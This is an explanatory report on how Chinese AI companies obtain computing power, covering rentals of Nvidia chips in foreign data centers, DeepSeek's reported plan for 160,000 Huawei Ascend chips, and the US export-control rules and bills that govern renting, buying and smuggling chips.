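# Two ways Chinese AI firms get computing power: renting Nvidia chips abroad and DeepSeek's Huawei cluster

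## What was reported in September 2026, and what do the terms mean?

Chinese AI companies need very large numbers of specialized chips, but US law keeps them from buying the best ones, which the American company Nvidia designs. Some rent Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, some use Chinese chips, mainly Huawei's, and several do both. On September 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei processors at a data center in Inner Mongolia, a region in northern China. The plan is unusually large for one that uses Chinese chips. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter.

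DeepSeek develops large language models, AI systems that write text and code in response to users' requests. Nvidia's chips are the usual hardware for such models. However, the US government restricts sales of the most powerful Nvidia chips to China, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160000 Huawei chips to power AI push*. Huawei, a telecommunications company based in Shenzhen, sells AI chips under the name Ascend, and the research group Epoch AI describes it as China's leading designer of such chips. The brokerage Bernstein expects Huawei to take more than half of China's AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia about 8 percent, according to *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

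Before September, Bloomberg had reported that DeepSeek was developing a data center campus of about one gigawatt near the city of Ulanqab, but the choice of chip supplier was still unclear, according to The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia*. The September story added the number of chips, 160,000, and the model, Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei confirmed the plan, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026), and TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cautioned that the timing and scale were reported plans, not a completed deployment.

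The accounts conflict even on the number. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* says nobody had disclosed the size of the order, the chip model, or whether DeepSeek had signed a contract. Perhaps The Next Web meant that the companies hadn't disclosed these details, or perhaps it worked from an early version of Bloomberg's story. Channel Insider and Outlook Business both credit Bloomberg with the figure and the model, so Bloomberg almost certainly printed them. Their reports add no evidence that the plan exists, because all these articles rely on the same unnamed people.

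These retellings cover the Huawei plan and the limits on Nvidia's sales, but not the renting of chips abroad. The reporting on rentals comes largely from other newsrooms. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers* relays the Financial Times on Chinese companies that lease capacity in Southeast Asia from non-Chinese operators, and 虎嗅网 credits the same newspaper with reporting a lease of about 100,000 advanced chips. Because the two topics have separate sources, doubts about the reporting on one do not automatically apply to the other.

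### Chips, training and inference

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. A model can be treated here as a long list of numbers called parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion of them, according to 虎嗅网's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), an essay on where Chinese firms have looked for computing power. To produce each fragment of an answer, the hardware multiplies the numbers that stand for the user's text by some or all of the parameters and adds up the results. An accelerator does many thousands of these multiplications at once, far more than an ordinary processor. It needs fast memory close by so that its arithmetic units don't sit idle while parameters arrive. At one byte per parameter, V4-Pro takes up 1.6 terabytes. No single accelerator has that much memory, so an operator has to spread even one copy of the model over several chips.

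"Compute" means the computing power these chips supply, whether a company owns or rents them. A program gives much the same result on a rented chip as on an owned one, so the difference can be slight for engineers, but the law has treated renting and owning very differently.

Training means producing or improving a model by adjusting its parameters. The chips process enormous amounts of text, compute how far off the model's predictions are, and change the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeatedly. Because the chips all work on one model, they must keep exchanging results, so the connections between them matter almost as much as the chips themselves. 虎嗅网 describes runs in which thousands of accelerators work together for months and losing one interrupts the whole job. Engineers therefore periodically save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the parameters and everything else needed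 to resume from that point.

Inference means running a finished model, whose parameters no longer change, to answer users. Separate groups of chips, even in different buildings, can serve different users, and if one group fails, the operator can send its users to another. A service with many users still needs a great deal of hardware for inference, but the chips in a data center don't all have to work as one machine. TechNode, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that DeepSeek wants the Huawei chips in its Inner Mongolia plan for inference and currently has no plans to train on them.

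### Export controls and the measure they use

Export controls are US rules that require a government license to send listed goods or technology to certain countries or companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them for AI chips. In the classic case, a company physically ships chips from one country to another, and BIS can require a license for the shipment.

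Remote access does not fit that picture well because nothing is physically shipped. An engineer in Beijing logs in to a data center in Malaysia, uploads a program and some data, runs the program on the chips there, and downloads the result. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the US government was mapping how Chinese firms legally rent chips they cannot buy. In November, BIS introduced a rule requiring a license for large amounts of such access.

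To write rules of this kind, BIS needs a way to compare chips of different designs. Its yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

The second factor is included because chips can trade precision for speed. A chip can often process 4-bit numbers, which are less precise, twice as fast as 8-bit numbers. Without this factor, a manufacturer could double the same chip's rating by choosing the 4-bit format.

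For example, the TPP of Huawei's Ascend 950DT can be calculated from the speed of a SuperPoD, which links 8,192 of these chips so that they work as one machine. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster touting 1 FP4 ZettaFLOPS performance* gives the SuperPoD's speed as 8 exaflops with 8-bit numbers, or 8 million trillion operations per second. Dividing by 8,192 gives about 977 trillion operations per second for each chip, and multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of roughly 7,800. The 4-bit figure gives the same result, since 16 exaflops across 8,192 chips is about 1,953 trillion operations per second each, and multiplying by 4 bits gives roughly 7,800.

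虎嗅网 equates the November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP with about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, which works out to about 16,000 TPP per chip. By this measure, one Ascend 950DT has about half the power of one H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022.

TPP measures only a chip's theoretical peak speed. It leaves out memory, the connections between chips, and software, which Epoch AI points out determines how much of the hardware a user can actually use. Two chips with the same TPP can differ considerably in practice, so comparing 160,000 chips of one make with some number of another requires more than TPP.

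### Buying, smuggling and renting

News stories often describe a Chinese company as "using" or "having access to" Nvidia's advanced chips. That can mean three quite different things.

The company may have bought the chips legally, either because the seller had a license or because the rules at the time did not require one. The buyer then owns the chips and can keep them in China. DeepSeek did this on a considerable scale. Its technical report on V3, a model it released in December 2024, lists the training hardware as 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with the rules of the time. When Washington tightens the rules, new deliveries stop, but the chips already in China stay there. Techzine treats DeepSeek as an exception among Chinese developers because it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans and could keep training at home while others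 leased capacity abroad.

Smuggling also brings the chips into China, but against the rules. It is a form of diversion, the general term in export law for moving controlled chips to a buyer or country that the rules forbid. In the best-known allegation, the technology news site The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model with thousands of smuggled chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* describes the alleged method. It began with a lawful stage, in which Southeast Asian data centers took delivery of the chips and Nvidia or a partner firm set them up and checked that they worked. Dealers later took the servers apart, got the hardware through customs under false pretenses, and reassembled the systems in China. According to Bloomberg's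 *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the dismantling came after companies that develop server equipment had inspected the installations.

In a rental, an operator outside China, for example in Malaysia or Indonesia, owns the chips and keeps them there, and the Chinese customer pays to use them over a network. The customer sends data abroad and receives the results, including the finished model at the end of a training run. When the contract ends, the customer keeps only those results.

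Renting and the alleged smuggling are easy to confuse partly because they can start the same way. In both, an operator in Southeast Asia lawfully receives Nvidia servers, installs them and passes an inspection. The difference is whether the servers then stay in the building. Inspectors therefore cannot identify a dishonest operator on the day of installation. Examining the finished model doesn't help either, since a model trained on Blackwell chips in Malaysia need not look any different from one trained on them in China. Determining whether a company broke the rules requires finding out where the chips were during training.

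DeepSeek plans to buy chips from Huawei, a Chinese maker, for a data center in Inner Mongolia, China, so the immediate limit on the plan is how many chips Huawei can produce. *DeepSeek plans massive Huawei chip order for Mongolia data center* (The News International, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials have asserted that DeepSeek also obtained Nvidia Blackwell chips and installed them in Inner Mongolia. It adds that Bloomberg had not independently verified this. If the officials are right, DeepSeek has Nvidia chips in the same region where it plans to use Huawei's. Unlike most reporting in this area, the claim comes from named institutions, but it falls short of proof because it is an assertion by officials who are themselves in a dispute with China over chips.

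### Documents and unnamed sources

A few facts about DeepSeek and its hardware are on the public record. DeepSeek disclosed in its technical report that it used H800s for V3. On September 30, 2026, the company released software components for running and developing models on Ascend chips, according to 虎嗅网, and outside programmers can inspect the code. The documented speed of the Ascend 950DT is a claim by Huawei, the seller, not a customer's measurement.

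The evidence for the September plan is weaker, because unnamed people are the only source for the number of chips and their purpose. The software release makes the plan more believable, since a company would be unlikely to write so much code for Ascend chips unless it intended to use many of them. But the release doesn't support the figure of 160,000 in particular, because it would be equally consistent with an order a tenth of that size.

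According to The Decoder, the smuggling allegation comes from six unnamed people. *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, a report in The Information, relies on two more. It says DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that using more domestic chips for training is a major priority. This seems slightly at odds with Bloomberg's statement that the company has no current plans to train on the 950DT. Both can be true if Liang meant a different chip or a later date, but readers can't question either outlet's sources to find out.

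The evidence on rentals has improved since September. On November 12 Reuters reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve Nvidia capacity overseas because they feared new US curbs on remote use. The Business Times in Singapore carried the story as *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity as spy scandal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's blog post *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) traces the story to three unnamed people and points out that the rule the companies feared was not yet final. One week later BIS put its rule on remote access into force, so the restriction is now a published regulation, but the report of a rush to rent still depends on those three people.

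## Why was it legal to rent chips that could not be bought?

US export law applies when someone sends goods, software or technology abroad or transfers them to a new holder. A data center that rents out its chips does neither. BIS first stated this view of cloud services in writing in 2009, and the view still held in early November 2026, when Chinese companies were training large language models on rented chips.

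### The opinions of 2009 and 2014

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations and answers questions about them in letters called advisory opinions. In a January 2009 opinion, it said that the regulations do not apply to cloud computing, the sale of computing power over the internet, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (BIS, 2009).

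Two other answers in the letter later mattered for Chinese customers. A provider does not normally count as the exporter of results that a foreign customer downloads from the provider's computers, because the customer gets the main benefit. The provider also doesn't have to ask about the customer's nationality.

BIS did set limits. A provider that sends a customer non-public software or manuals is exporting them in the ordinary sense. An American needs a license to provide a computing service that they know will directly help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, or work on missiles in certain countries, even though the service itself falls outside the regulations. BIS also sometimes allows a computer to be exported on condition that nationals of countries such as Iran or North Korea do not use it. That condition can still apply when the computer's new owner sells only a service,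 although BIS waived it for clouds where nobody can tell which machine a customer is using.

The second letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), concerned online shops whose customers run a program on the seller's server instead of downloading it. BIS again found that no software was exported, even if the customer was a foreign government, though it acknowledged that some technology might be exported in the process. DeButts (2014), writing on a technology-law blog, called this the third BIS opinion on cloud services and thought it completed the guidance for providers.

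These letters were not regulations. BIS relied on the facts the requester supplied in 2009 and warned that different facts could bring different obligations. But lawyers read the letters as settling the general point. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that before November 2026 the controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to customers in countries where the chips themselves needed a license.

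### What the chip controls covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first broad controls on advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them on October 7, 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A Chinese company could try to get around a control on shipments to China by having a subsidiary in another country buy the chips. Since November 17, 2023, BIS has therefore also required a license for sales to any company, wherever it is located, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.

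Suppose that in early 2026 a Chinese AI company wants to use 1,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Malaysia. If its Malaysian subsidiary orders them, the seller needs a license because the subsidiary's parent is in China. The application would probably fail. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased license review for some chips going to China but kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

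Suppose a Malaysian-owned operator orders the same 1,000 chips. It has no Chinese parent, and shipments to Malaysia did not in themselves need a license at that time, so it could install the chips and lawfully rent all of them to the Chinese company. But it would need a license to sell them to the company's Malaysian subsidiary, because the rules also cover transfers within a country.

The control on ownership still had some effect, because the Chinese company had to find an operator, pay the operator's profit margin, and accept that it could lose access when the contract ended. But the control did not limit how much computing power the company could use.

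Chinese companies could also lawfully rent chips in American data centers, as Tan (2026) notes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment. Selling chips to a company operating in the United States isn't an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. Tan thinks Chinese firms probably preferred to rent in other countries because the U.S. government can collect intelligence more easily at home, but says there is little information about rentals in the United States.

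### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025), which extended the license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes easier terms for 18 allied countries and for data center operators that BIS had approved. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule.

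The rule would mainly have given BIS some control over the operators. The Malaysian operator in the example would have needed a license or some form of approval to get its chips, and BIS could then have set terms for the operator's customers. The rule would not have banned renting to Chinese customers outright, and Tan calls its provisions on cloud access "limited steps".

It also put a new control on the weights, or parameters, of certain advanced models, unless the developer published them. This could have affected customers who rented chips for training, because they take the trained weights with them when the run ends.

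None of this took effect in practice. In May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Trump administration's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. On the same day, it issued a policy statement that seemed to address renting directly. It warned that sellers might need a license to supply chips to a cloud provider if they knew the provider would use them to train AI models for companies based in China.

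That sentence, read alone, would have covered most of the rentals in Southeast Asia. But Wiley's alert on the announcement, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, explains that the warning rested on older "catch-all" controls, which apply when someone knows that a model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training a commercial chatbot for a Chinese customer did not meet that test, so ordinary rentals remained legal. The statement probably did make cautious sellers ask more questions, since a general-purpose model can have military users too.

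### The guidance on Chinese subsidiaries

The withdrawal made the rules for Chinese-owned companies abroad unclear. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement for the most powerful chips into the same section as its new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some sellers could ask whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed too.

BIS took a year to answer publicly. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, stated that the 2023 requirement had applied all along. In June, its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the requirement also covers products containing the chips, such as complete servers.

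Some Chinese companies had apparently acted on the other reading. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* reports, citing the South China Morning Post, that Chinese AI firms had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy advanced chips. One unnamed source put the total in the hundreds of thousands. That is a large number to base on one person's estimate, and the article refers to chips in one place and servers in another, although a server usually holds several chips.

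Tom's Hardware presents the guidance as closing a loophole. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, quotes trade lawyers who saw the guidance as more of a clarification than a new restriction. China's Ministry of Commerce nevertheless accused the United States of abusing export controls. The guidance's text supports the lawyers' view, since BIS invoked a 2023 requirement and created no new one. In practice, though, a seller that had stopped applying for licenses now had to start again.

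The guidance did not restrict renting. BIS said that genuine data center operators could keep using their existing chips until further notice. If anything, the guidance gave Chinese companies another reason to rent, because it confirmed that buying through a subsidiary required a license.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress had been trying to close the gap since at least 2024, when the House passed the first Remote Access Security Act, which stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler brought a revised version to the House floor on January 12, 2026, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to *Remote Access Security Act*, a page on the bill tracker The Lobby.

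The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law that gives BIS its current powers over exports. It would let the Commerce Department control remote access by foreign persons, and would extend the licensing rules and criminal penalties to cover it. BIS could then require the Malaysian operator to get a license before its Chinese customer logged in, regardless of who had bought the chips or when they had arrived. According to Tan, the bill would also cover data centers in the United States. The bill would not restrict anyone until BIS wrote the regulations.

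The Senate sent the House bill to its Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, which already had a companion bill that Senator David McCormick introduced in December 2025. Both bills were still in committee in June 2026, according to the *Remote Access Security Act* pages on the trackers PolicySoup and WTFVote. As of August, the Senate had still not passed the House bill.

On June 26, 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar announced a narrower proposal, the Cloud Security Act. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (IANS, 2026) describes a voluntary scheme under which cloud companies could tell the Commerce Department if they suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. Existing privacy law makes such reports legally risky. *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (Ripon Advance, 2026), citing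 the bill's text, describes a stricter rule that would require American cloud companies to find out whether certain foreign entities are using US data centers to train AI models.

Gottheimer spoke of giving companies the legal clarity to report, and Moolenaar spoke of requiring them to verify who their users are. The bill may well do both, but it mainly covers American providers, so it would do little about a Malaysian-owned operator renting chips to a Chinese company.

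### The enforcement review of August 2026

In August, BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese AI firms get access to Nvidia hardware abroad, Bloomberg reported. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* relays that the staff were drawing up two lists of countries. One was for countries where black markets move restricted chips into China, and tracking that smuggling is ordinary work for an enforcement office. The other was for countries where Chinese firms use the chips remotely, which was lawful at the time.

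The review followed the July release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American systems. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. According to Bloomberg, the official had not coordinated this statement with the Commerce Department. The review began a few days later.

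Some officials in the administration had long wanted to restrict remote access, but before then the Commerce Department had shelved draft rules, including one to limit sales to Malaysia and Thailand, and President Trump had cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. A list of countries where firms rent chips lawfully is of little use to a prosecutor and would be more useful to officials drafting a new rule, although Bloomberg's account does not establish that this was the list's purpose.

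### Did BIS have authority over cloud services?

The Next Web doubted whether BIS could police cloud deals, since its powers developed around controlling the movement of physical goods. The agency's letters support that doubt. The House bill does too, because Congress would have less reason to grant BIS a power it clearly had.

Tan gives a different answer for data centers outside the United States. BIS controls the export of the chips, so it can attach conditions to the export license, including conditions on whom the buyer may serve. The 2009 letter describes an early case, in which computers were exported on condition that certain nationals not use them. Tan agrees that BIS has few tools for data centers on American soil, where no export takes place.

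Tan's answer has a practical difficulty, because BIS can attach a condition only where a seller needs a license, and after May 2025 sellers to a Malaysian-owned operator generally did not need one. BIS would first have had to require a license. It did so in November 2026, and made the license depend partly on whether the data center would supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS called this "a logical extension of existing controls". Wiley's lawyers think the rule narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it. A company could still challenge the rule in court, but BIS clearly did not think it had to wait for the Senate.

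If BIS could have acted earlier, it may have held off because, as Tan suggests, officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat. Rentals also earned money for American companies and might have let US intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers were doing. Washington could no longer threaten a ban once it had imposed one, and Beijing could respond by restricting rare earth exports, as it had in 2025 after an earlier extension of US controls. Supporters of a ban reply that it makes no sense to forbid the sale of a chip while letting the same customer use it over the internet. Lawler has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the controls.

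Tan describes the rentals as "perfectly legal", and the published opinions support that for ordinary commercial work. But the law firm Morrison Foerster says the November rule also contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects with Chinese customers (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An operator accused over such a project could cite BIS's letters from 2009 and 2014, but BIS could reply that it wrote them to other companies about other facts.

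## How do Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips abroad, and who does it?

Chinese companies usually rent Nvidia chips from foreign operators, often on multi-year contracts. The best-documented customers are the large technology companies Alibaba (online shopping and cloud computing), ByteDance (owner of TikTok) and Tencent (owner of the messaging app WeChat). Smaller AI developers such as Moonshot AI have reportedly rented too. By late 2026, renting had become a "crucial workaround" for Chinese companies that wanted to train cutting-edge models, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story.

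### From the purchase of the chips to the finished model

The operator first has to buy the chips. Datasection, a Japanese company that moved from marketing services into AI data centers in 2024, owns its Nvidia chips and rents out the computing power, according to Benzinga (2025). In May 2026 it agreed to pay the manufacturer Compal $325 million for 635 servers, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*. The servers contain 5,080 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 chips.

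An operator would take a large risk if it spent that much without a customer. When Datasection agreed in July 2025 to buy 5,000 B200 chips, also Blackwells, for $272 million, it was backed by a three-year customer contract worth $406 million. These figures come secondhand from the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, whose news page draws on Financial Times reporting. If the contract covers all 5,000 chips around the clock, the customer pays about $3.10 per chip per hour. The $134 million difference has to cover electricity, the building, staff and loans before Datasection makes a profit, but Datasection still owns the chips when the contract ends.

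The operator puts the servers in a data center that it owns or leases. The data center provides power, cooling and network connections. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies and data center operators are also expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. However, a seller would need a license to supply them with advanced chips.

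The lease lets the customer use the chips for a fixed period. Tencent's contracts with Datasection reportedly last three years, with options to extend. In Southeast Asia, Chinese customers have reserved much of the planned capacity for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

An intermediary sometimes signs the lease for the company that uses the chips. Almost all of Datasection's revenue from AI data centers comes through a Tokyo firm called NauNau Japan, and Alibaba reportedly reaches chips in Malaysia through a Singaporean shell company it ultimately owns. The Next Web notes that operators rarely name their Chinese clients and that the clients keep their distance, even though the rules permitted the deals. An operator's accounts may therefore name only the intermediary.

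The customer then has to get its data to the chips. It can use a network, but some training datasets are too large to send conveniently that way. In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal story. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Sending that much data would take about a week at one gigabit per second, and more than two months at a tenth of that speed. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers in a Malaysian data center, or roughly 2,400 chips if each server held eight.

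During training, the customer chooses the program and the data. Its engineers can start and monitor the run from China because the heavy data traffic is between chips inside the data center. The operator's technicians replace failed parts and keep the machines running. The operator can also cut off the customer's access, but it doesn't need to know what model the customer is training.

The customer then copies the finished model home. This is much easier than sending the data out, because a model is usually far smaller than its training data. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is 1.6 terabytes and would take under four hours to send over the same gigabit line.

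### Training abroad and serving users at home

Once the model is in China, its owner can run it on Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* reports that companies train on Nvidia chips abroad and increasingly use chips from Huawei and other local suppliers to answer users in China. A company may therefore be a large customer of both a Malaysian operator and Huawei.

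Chinese data rules push companies toward this arrangement. Private data cannot leave China, according to Tom's Hardware, so a company that wants to train further on its Chinese users' data has to do so there, even if it trained the original model abroad. For example, a company that trained a chatbot in Malaysia on public web pages would have to bring the model back to China to improve it with conversations from its Chinese app. This further training usually needs much less computing power than the original training, so weaker or scarcer chips are less of a problem.

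These rules don't stop a company from serving foreign users from a foreign data center. ByteDance planned to use rented chips in Malaysia partly to meet demand from customers worldwide, according to Reuters. When Moonshot approached European data centers in 2026, it mainly wanted capacity for inference but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Rented capacity is therefore not all for training, and published accounts rarely show how much is.

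### Who rents, and how many chips?

The Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal first reported most of the larger cases, usually citing unnamed people. The table gives the original source of each report.

| Customer | Location | Chips | Value | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Chinese company | Malaysia | About 300 servers | Not reported | Wall Street Journal, 2025 |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Southeast Asia | Accounts differ on the type; number not reported | Not reported | Financial Times, November 2025 |
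| Tencent | Japan and Australia | Much of a stock of 15,000 Blackwell chips | More than $1.2 billion in contracts | Financial Times, December 2025 |
| Several Chinese developers | Southeast Asia and the Middle East | Rubin systems, under negotiation | Not reported | Wall Street Journal, early 2026 |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s, planned | More than $2.5 billion in hardware | Wall Street Journal, March 2026 |
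| Moonshot | Thailand | GB300s, number not reported | Not reported | White House official, July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Indonesia | Blackwell chips, number not reported | $150 million, deal dropped | The Information, November 2026 |

The November 2025 story covered Alibaba and ByteDance, whose Qwen and Doubao model families are among China's best known. Both companies leased capacity from non-Chinese operators based in Singapore and Malaysia. Operators in Singapore told the Financial Times that Chinese demand had grown since April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China. One data center executive there called renting "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers, according to TechSpot. According to Techzine, Chinese firms rented abroad because of the export controls and because demand for training capacity was growing faster than China could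 build data centers.

The retellings differ on which chips the two companies rented. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) names the H20, while TechSpot and Tom's Hardware refer to the much faster H100 family and the older A100. Semafor is probably mistaken, because a customer outside China could rent an H100 and had little reason to train on a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy the export rules. The H20 also appears elsewhere in the story as the chip that Washington had just restricted.

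Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, one person told Reuters, and Alibaba had planned to spend even more on Nvidia hardware overseas. Reuters discusses renting and buying together, so it is unclear how much either company planned to spend on renting alone.

#### Tencent in Japan and Australia

Tencent's case is the best documented. Datasection announced deals for 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka and Sydney and said that "one of the world's largest cloud-service providers" would use them, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Datasection's accounts for the year to March 2026 show 30.5 billion yen of revenue from NauNau Japan, so there is certainly a large customer behind an intermediary.

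The evidence that this customer is Tencent comes from unnamed sources. The Financial Times cited people familiar with the matter, and Barron's cited someone who had learned of the connection through business dealings in Japan. The claim is more credible because two newsrooms named the same company, although they may have spoken to the same people. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, answered, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*.

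Accounts of the deal's size also vary. The Carnegie Endowment describes a $1.2 billion deal for 15,000 B200 chips. In *China's Tencent Gains Access to the "Banned" NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 AI Chips*, Zuhair quotes a Financial Times passage in which Tencent gets only "a significant portion" of the 15,000. Datasection's stock also includes B300s as well as B200s. The quoted passage is closer to the original reporting, so 15,000 is better read as an upper limit on what Tencent got from these contracts.

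#### ByteDance in Malaysia

ByteDance's plan was larger but less certain. It was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian operator, to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026. Each system holds 72 chips, for a total of about 36,000. Aolani would buy the systems from the server company Aivres and run them itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Nvidia considered the arrangement legal as long as Aolani built the cluster in line with US export controls, and Aolani told Reuters it follows those controls.

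At the time, Aolani was operating with only about $100 million of hardware, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. The Standard says the planned cluster would cost $2.5 billion, about 25 times as much, if the plan went ahead. Some headlines were therefore premature in saying that ByteDance "gets access" to the chips. ByteDance was also discussing capacity in Indonesia, according to The Decoder.

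#### The talks about Rubin

Rubin is Nvidia's chip generation after Blackwell. Nvidia presented it in January 2026 and named American customers but no Chinese ones. Soon afterward, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese developers were negotiating to rent Rubin systems in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* relays the story, which mentions no number of chips or signed contract. The article also says such deals had been considered legal "up until the middle of this week", but ordinary commercial rentals stayed legal until November.

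According to the same article, renting chips is a poor substitute for owning them. A tenant may have to share capacity, wait in a queue, and accept the operator's schedule for installing new machines. It also has less freedom to adapt the hardware to its software. People who had rented Blackwells told the Wall Street Journal that it was costly and awkward. But a company that leases an entire cluster for three years has few of the problems of one that competes for spare machines by the week. Tom's Hardware accepts that a developer who can rent enough systems may train models without much trouble.

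### The accusation against Moonshot

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips, probably to train its models. Moonshot had released its Kimi K3 model the week before. Kratsios wrote that the company "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The GB300 is one of the most powerful products in Nvidia's Blackwell line.

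Kratsios's sentence contains two claims with different legal consequences. If Moonshot acquired the servers itself, someone probably broke the export rules, since the United States bars sales of Blackwells to Chinese companies. If Moonshot only used servers in Thailand that belonged to someone else, it may have done what Tencent reportedly did in Japan, which was legal at the time. Some reports combine the two claims. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that Moonshot acquired the servers and then used those same servers in Thailand, which Kratsios's wording does not establish.

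Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters and did not answer Bloomberg's request for comment. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded". He was also responding to a separate accusation, that Moonshot had copied the abilities of an American model, and did not specifically address the Thai data center. Kratsios published no evidence with his post and did not name the Thai party.

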